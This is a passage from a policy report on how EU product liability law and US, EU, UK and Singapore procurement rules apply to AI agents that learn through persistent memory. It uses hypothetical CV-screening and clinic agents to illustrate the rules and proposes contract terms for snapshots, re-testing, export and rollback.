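The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products even if nobody was at fault. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still cover earlier products.

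Rejected applicants will gain little from the directive, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

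Another hypothetical agent illustrates how the directive works. A clinic uses an agent that reminds patients to take their medicine and learns from nurses' corrections. The agent turns a nurse's note about one patient into a general rule, and another patient takes a double dose and falls ill.

When deciding whether the agent was defective, a court must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The supplier therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the memory was empty when the agent was sold. It also can't argue that a software defect arose only after the sale if it still controlled the software. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can make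 a manufacturer liable for as long as it has that control.

The patient would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be nearly impossible without the agent's memory and logs, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
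- If the supplier doesn't disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

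The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with replays. But disclosure covers only evidence the supplier still has. Claims can generally arise for ten years after a product goes on the market, while the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A supplier that deletes its logs early cannot disclose them, though it also loses evidence that could clear it.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability by showing that the defect is in a part they didn't change. Under the recitals, an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as newly supplied when the change happens.

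As with Article 25 of the AI Act, the clinic's position would therefore depend on how the agent changed. Ordinary corrections by nurses would very likely be within the supplier's control, but loading another hospital's memory without the supplier's consent might well be outside it.

These rules will apply to companies through national law, which may arrive late. Januschewsky reports that the Austrian government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

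### Should the provider or the deployer carry the burden?

The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it designed how the agent learns and can fix the clean-up routine for all fifty customers at once. It also knows far more about the agent than an applicant or a small employer, so it can investigate at lower cost.

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that its recruiters wrote the corrections and it decided to rely on the rankings. The provider may have no right to read a memory full of applicants' personal details. If the provider had to pay for any harm caused by what its customers taught the agent, careless employers would have less reason to supervise their recruiters, and providers might raise their prices or remove useful learning features.

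The provider and the deployer should share responsibility for harm. The provider should be responsible for how the agent learns and whether anyone can trace what it has learned. The deployer should be responsible for what its staff taught the agent, and for failing to test it or to act on a bad result. If one party controls the records and can't produce them, their absence shouldn't count against the other.

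None of this should delay a remedy for the carer, whose most direct claim is against the employer. Under EU equal-treatment law, an applicant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. A paired-CV test result could be one of those facts, if the applicant learns of it. Even then, the replays show only that the carer lost a place near the top of the list because of the instruction, not that the carer would otherwise have got the job.

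The proposed AI Liability Directive might have made it easier to claim for harm that product liability doesn't cover, but the Commission withdrew it. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of suppliers. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

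## What do purchasing rules and contracts ask for, and what do they leave out?

Until lawmakers decide who is liable for harm like the carer's, buyers have to protect themselves mainly through their contracts. Public purchasing rules include some terms worth copying. For example, US federal agencies can test a supplier's live system with their own cases and have their data deleted when the contract ends. But the rules on system changes mostly cover new models, versions and features, so they usually don't apply when an agent writes to its memory.

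### The memorandum for US federal agencies

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets the rules that most US federal agencies follow when they buy AI. The Office of Management and Budget issued it as M-25-22. It doesn't cover national security systems or common products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

Contracts must let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. For its own evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined. M-25-22 adds that the vendor should not have access to these data, and that they should match the data the system handles at work as closely as possible. An agency that bought the CV-screening agent could therefore run the paired-CV test on the copy its recruiters had taught. It would need to switch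 off memory writing first, because the agent might otherwise save the test CVs in a store that the vendor can read.

M-25-22's terms on system changes are weaker. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor roll it back if it fails. Agencies "should consider" asking for notice of new AI features. The career-gap instruction was neither a new version nor a new feature, so an agency could adopt both suggestions and never be told about it. M-25-22 also doesn't require vendors to keep logs of what a system does or to report incidents by a deadline.

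Some agencies will get more protection because of how they use the agent. M-25-22 requires extra risk management for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's access to employment. CV screening would often qualify. The contract must then ensure compliance with a companion memorandum, M-25-21, and the vendor should supply enough information for an impact assessment.

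When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should settle its continuing rights to "any data or derived products". The career-gap instruction is a derived product, because the agent made it from the recruiters' corrections.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many US agencies buy through. After two public drafts, it issued a standard AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. The clause explicitly covers agentic systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

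The table draws on Will's report and on *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends the clause as a starting point for private buyers.

| Subject | What the clause provides | Would it reach the career-gap instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the system perform worse | Only if the supplier notices the instruction and accepts that it is a change |
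| New models | Reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to a replacement for at least 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) while the old model still runs | No, but the buyer could test the new model with the old memory |
| Testing | The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | Yes, if the tests measure the effect of career gaps |
| Records | A summary of the agent's intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved | Yes, if the system records which notes it retrieved |
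| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | It would stop the harm but leave the instruction in memory |
| Exit | Permanent deletion of government data, including search indexes, backups and derivatives, with written proof | Yes |

Zava points out that the seven-day deadline runs from the day the supplier identifies the change, so it gives no advance warning. The deadline also gives suppliers little reason to look for changes, because a supplier that never tests what its customers' agents have learned may never have anything to report.

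GSA's June draft went further, requiring 30 days' notice before planned material changes (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). At a public session in July, commenters called both the 30-day and the seven-day notice commercially impracticable, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. The objection is reasonable for memory writes, because a supplier can't give a month's notice of something a recruiter will type tomorrow. But a supplier can announce a new clean-up routine in advance, and that warning would have been more useful here.

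According to Zava, the duty to supply records applies only as far as the system "performs and records those functions". If a supplier's agent logs nothing about memory, the supplier has nothing to summarise, although the clause calls for best efforts to develop a required capability missing at the start. Zava suggests asking for one summary during the pilot and looking for gaps. The employer could have its agent store a harmless preference and screen a few CVs, then check whether the summary shows that the agent retrieved the preference.

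The final clause also leaves some doubt about who controls the memory. The recruiters' corrections are clearly the buyer's because they are data the buyer submitted. The merged instruction is less clear because the supplier's software wrote it. In July, commenters asked GSA to exclude system-generated data such as logs from the definition of outputs, and Wiley reports that the final text excludes "technical system-level generated information". A supplier could argue that this exclusion covers both the merged instruction and the memory log.

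Another new definition that helps the buyer is "government usage context," which means records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A store of recruiters' preferences fits that description well. The wording resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the wording helps clarify the line but that much work remains. A contract could avoid argument over whether memory qualifies by naming persistent memory and its logs as the buyer's data.

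The deletion rule can destroy evidence that an applicant may need. It applies unless the government directs otherwise in writing, and an agency can't assume that records law will preserve the evidence. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that there is no single approach to deciding what to keep. An agency facing a complaint should therefore tell the supplier in writing, before the contract ends, to preserve the memory and its logs.

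### European and British terms

The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI come from a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission. The March 2025 edition has two non-binding versions, a full one for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A public body attaches the clauses to its main contract, which still has to cover payment, liability and intellectual property.

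The full version turns many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, into duties that the supplier owes the buyer, and it provides for audits. Its main advantage for now is that a hospital that signs these clauses today can enforce them as soon as the contract begins, while the Act's own duties for CV screening don't start until December 2027. The clauses don't settle whether the logs must include memory writes, because they largely follow the Act, which doesn't mention memory. The hospital would have to add that requirement in the technical annexes.

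The UK government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise public bodies to avoid depending on one vendor and to plan for managing a system throughout its life. This is sound advice for an agent that learns, but it is only guidance for buyers. A supplier has no duty to keep a snapshot or hand over a memory log unless the buyer writes that duty into the contract.

### What governments actually sign

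Good rules don't help if contracts leave them out. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, analyses state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

These are shares of provisions, not of contracts, so they don't show how many contracts lack an audit right. One well-written clause can be enough, and a long contract always contains a lot of boilerplate. Still, buyers seem to give these subjects little space in their contracts, some of which run for a decade or more. At its current rate, the CV agent would make about 800,000 memory writes in ten years.

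Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses aligned with NIST's framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet that vendors must provide at contract award and at each renewal. The fact sheet would be the easiest way to bring memory to a buyer's attention. It could state whether the agent stores information between sessions, who can write to the memory store, and whether the vendor has tested the agent with a full store. The standard clauses would take more work because NIST's framework doesn't specify how often to test or what to record.

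One state often negotiates a contract that other states then adopt. Kim and Kesari warn that this can lock many places into the same bad terms. Sharing contracts would spread a good clause on memory just as easily, and small towns would get terms they could not have negotiated alone.

### Schemes written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: limiting an agent's risks before use, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It lists memory as one of an agent's components and recommends a gradual rollout with continued monitoring.

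The employer might begin by using the CV agent in one department and comparing the agent's rankings with those of human recruiters. That could reveal a bad rule before the agent applied it to every vacancy, if the trial was long enough for the agent to learn one. The career-gap instruction took weeks to form, so a ten-day pilot would have ended before it appeared. The framework leaves the organisation to decide how long the trial should last and how much drift is acceptable. The authority both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industry, which gives it a reason to prefer flexible guidance.

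AIUC-1, the agent standard that AICPA now combines with SOC 2, calls for outside testing at least every three months. The CV agent makes about 20,000 memory writes in that time, compared with about 80,000 between ISO/IEC 42001's annual audits. But the tests would help this employer only if the testers used a copy of the agent with its memory in place.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs AIUC-1, also sells insurance for AI agents. It has a reason to want demanding tests, since it loses money if insured agents cause a lot of harm. But it also benefits when more companies seek the certificate, so it has an incentive not to make the certificate too hard to get. An insurer would examine memory more closely if its policies covered discrimination claims, so a buyer should read the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate.

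### Contract terms for memory

The hypothetical employer is a private company, so none of the public purchasing rules applies to its contract, though it can still borrow from them. It could also require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report before buying, but it would still need specific contract terms on memory.

| Subject | What the contract could provide | Closest public rule |
|---|---|---|
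| Ownership | The employer owns the corrections, everything the agent derives from them, and the log of memory writes | GSA's terms on government data |
| Exit | The supplier exports the memory as readable text with its provenance, then deletes every copy | GSA's deletion rule and M-25-22's terms on portability |
| Model swaps | The employer can test the new model with a snapshot of its own memory for 30 days | GSA's access to replacement models |
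| Snapshots | The employer can take a snapshot at any time and run tests on a copy | M-25-22's right to evaluate the system |
| Re-tests | The supplier supports a new test after a model swap, after a change to the clean-up routine, and after every 5,000 memory writes | M-25-22's regular evaluations, which go by date |
| Freezing and rollback | The employer can stop new writes, stop the agent reading its memory, or restore a snapshot | GSA's right to suspend use, and the rollback that M-25-22 encourages |

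Even if the employer owns the data, its contract needs to limit how the supplier uses them. M-25-22 requires contracts to ban suppliers from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without consent. That wouldn't clearly stop a supplier from copying the career-gap instruction into another customer's memory, because copying a note doesn't train a model. The employer should ban any use of its memory for other customers.

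The export has to be usable. Many agents search their memory with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another supplier's software may not be able to use them, and a person can't read them, so the employer needs the text, with links from each instruction to the corrections it came from. The employer should also run the paired-CV test before loading the export into a new agent. Otherwise it might change suppliers and keep the same unfair rule.

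For model swaps, both models should work from the same memory snapshot. The live agent makes about 6,600 memory writes in 30 days, so if only one copy kept updating its memory, the two would soon differ in memory as well as model, and the employer's comparison would reflect both.

The employer may also have less time than it expects. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave developers 61 days. Under GSA's clause, a contractor that depends on another company's model has five business days to pass on such a notice, so its customer could have only about 54 days. Zava notes that OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down on 30 November too. An employer that kept its test cases in such a tool would have to move them while testing the new model.

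Re-testing after every 5,000 writes would mean a test about every 23 days at the agent's current rate. The 5,000 figure is a suggestion, not an established threshold. The advantage of counting writes over setting a fixed date is that the next test comes sooner in a busy season, when there are more applicants and more corrections.

The contract should let the employer stop new writes to the agent's memory, stop the agent from reading it, and roll it back to an earlier version. Stopping new writes keeps the memory from getting worse while someone investigates, but the agent goes on using the career-gap instruction. Stopping reads removes the instruction's effect at once, along with that of every useful preference. Rolling back to a version saved before the instruction removes it and keeps the older preferences. The contract should set a deadline for each, such as one working day, and state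 that using these rights doesn't breach the agreement or raise the price. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the employer may have to suspend the whole system anyway if it threatens applicants' rights.

### Can small suppliers afford it?

Suppliers complain most often about the cost of terms like these. PSC (2026), a trade group for US government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. A rough calculation shows that the burden depends almost entirely on the kind of test.

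If a supplier runs the 770-trial test for rare harmful actions every month for each customer, and people judge the results, the work takes about 310 hours a year per customer. With fifty customers, it takes about 15,400 hours, or nine full-time employees, which is more than a supplier with a staff of twelve could manage.

The relative cost of testing also depends on a contract's value and length. At an assumed $100 an hour, those tests would cost about $31,000 a year. Kim and Kesari put the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million. The tests would take about 3% of that for a one-year contract and nearly a third for a ten-year contract.

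The other terms are far cheaper. The paired-CV test needs no human judge, because software can compare two positions in a ranking. Basic records of six months of memory writes for all fifty customers would fill only about one gigabyte. Exporting text and restoring a snapshot are ordinary software functions, though the supplier has to build them once. So a buyer can ask every supplier for records, export and rollback, and reserve the large trials for agents that could do serious harm.

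Open-ended liability can deter small suppliers too. GSA dealt with this by capping what a contractor pays for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the order. A private buyer could offer a similar cap in exchange for better access to evidence.

### Trade secrets

A supplier may refuse to share records because they would reveal how its product works. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements. The objection has some merit for the code of the clean-up routine, which a competitor might copy, but very little for the memory itself, which consists of what the employer's recruiters said and what the agent inferred from it.

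To find the career-gap problem, the employer needs to see that the routine turned four corrections into one instruction, and to test what that instruction does. It doesn't need the code. If a dispute depends on the code, the contract can let an independent auditor read it under a confidentiality agreement.

Some suppliers don't have the information. Many build their agents on another company's model and know little about its training. The Pentagon acknowledges this in its October guidance on buying language models, which concerns political neutrality, not memory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to the guidance, companies closer to the original developer generally have more information. The reverse is often true of memory, because the company that runs the harness can see every write and the model's developer may see none.

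### Buyers who can't use the evidence

Access to a snapshot is little use to an employer with nobody who can run it. Kim and Kesari found that many public agencies are poorly equipped to judge an AI system's performance, and a small private company is unlikely to do better. Zava similarly argues that a 30-day window for replacement models sets a deadline but doesn't help a buyer without its own tests.

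This is a good reason to ask for simple evidence, but not to give up the right to it. A personnel manager can understand that an eighteen-month gap moves an applicant down twenty places. M-25-22 lets vendors run the tests themselves as long as agencies monitor them closely and the results are detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The employer could use that arrangement and pay an outside tester to repeat one test a year. Buyers in the same industry could also share the cost of a set of test CVs, though they would need to replace the CVs regularly because suppliers would eventually learn their contents.

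### Writing rules too early

Most of the terms above assume that memory is text stored outside the model, so they could soon be out of date. If agents come to keep what they learn in their weights, nobody will be able to export a single preference as a sentence or delete it by removing a line. A contract that required readable notes might then discourage a better design, or a supplier might argue that its agent had no "memory".

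Contracts could partly allow for changes in memory design by defining memory as any information that the agent keeps from one session and that can affect a later one, wherever the supplier stores it. The rights to test the live agent and to restore an earlier state would still apply after a change of design, because neither depends on reading the agent's notes. The terms on provenance and export would need rewriting.

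Buyers can also plan to revise their terms. GSA published three versions of its clause between March and September 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come. A ten-year contract lacks this flexibility unless the parties write it in, so the employer should add a yearly review of the memory terms and a right to end the contract if the supplier changes how the agent learns.
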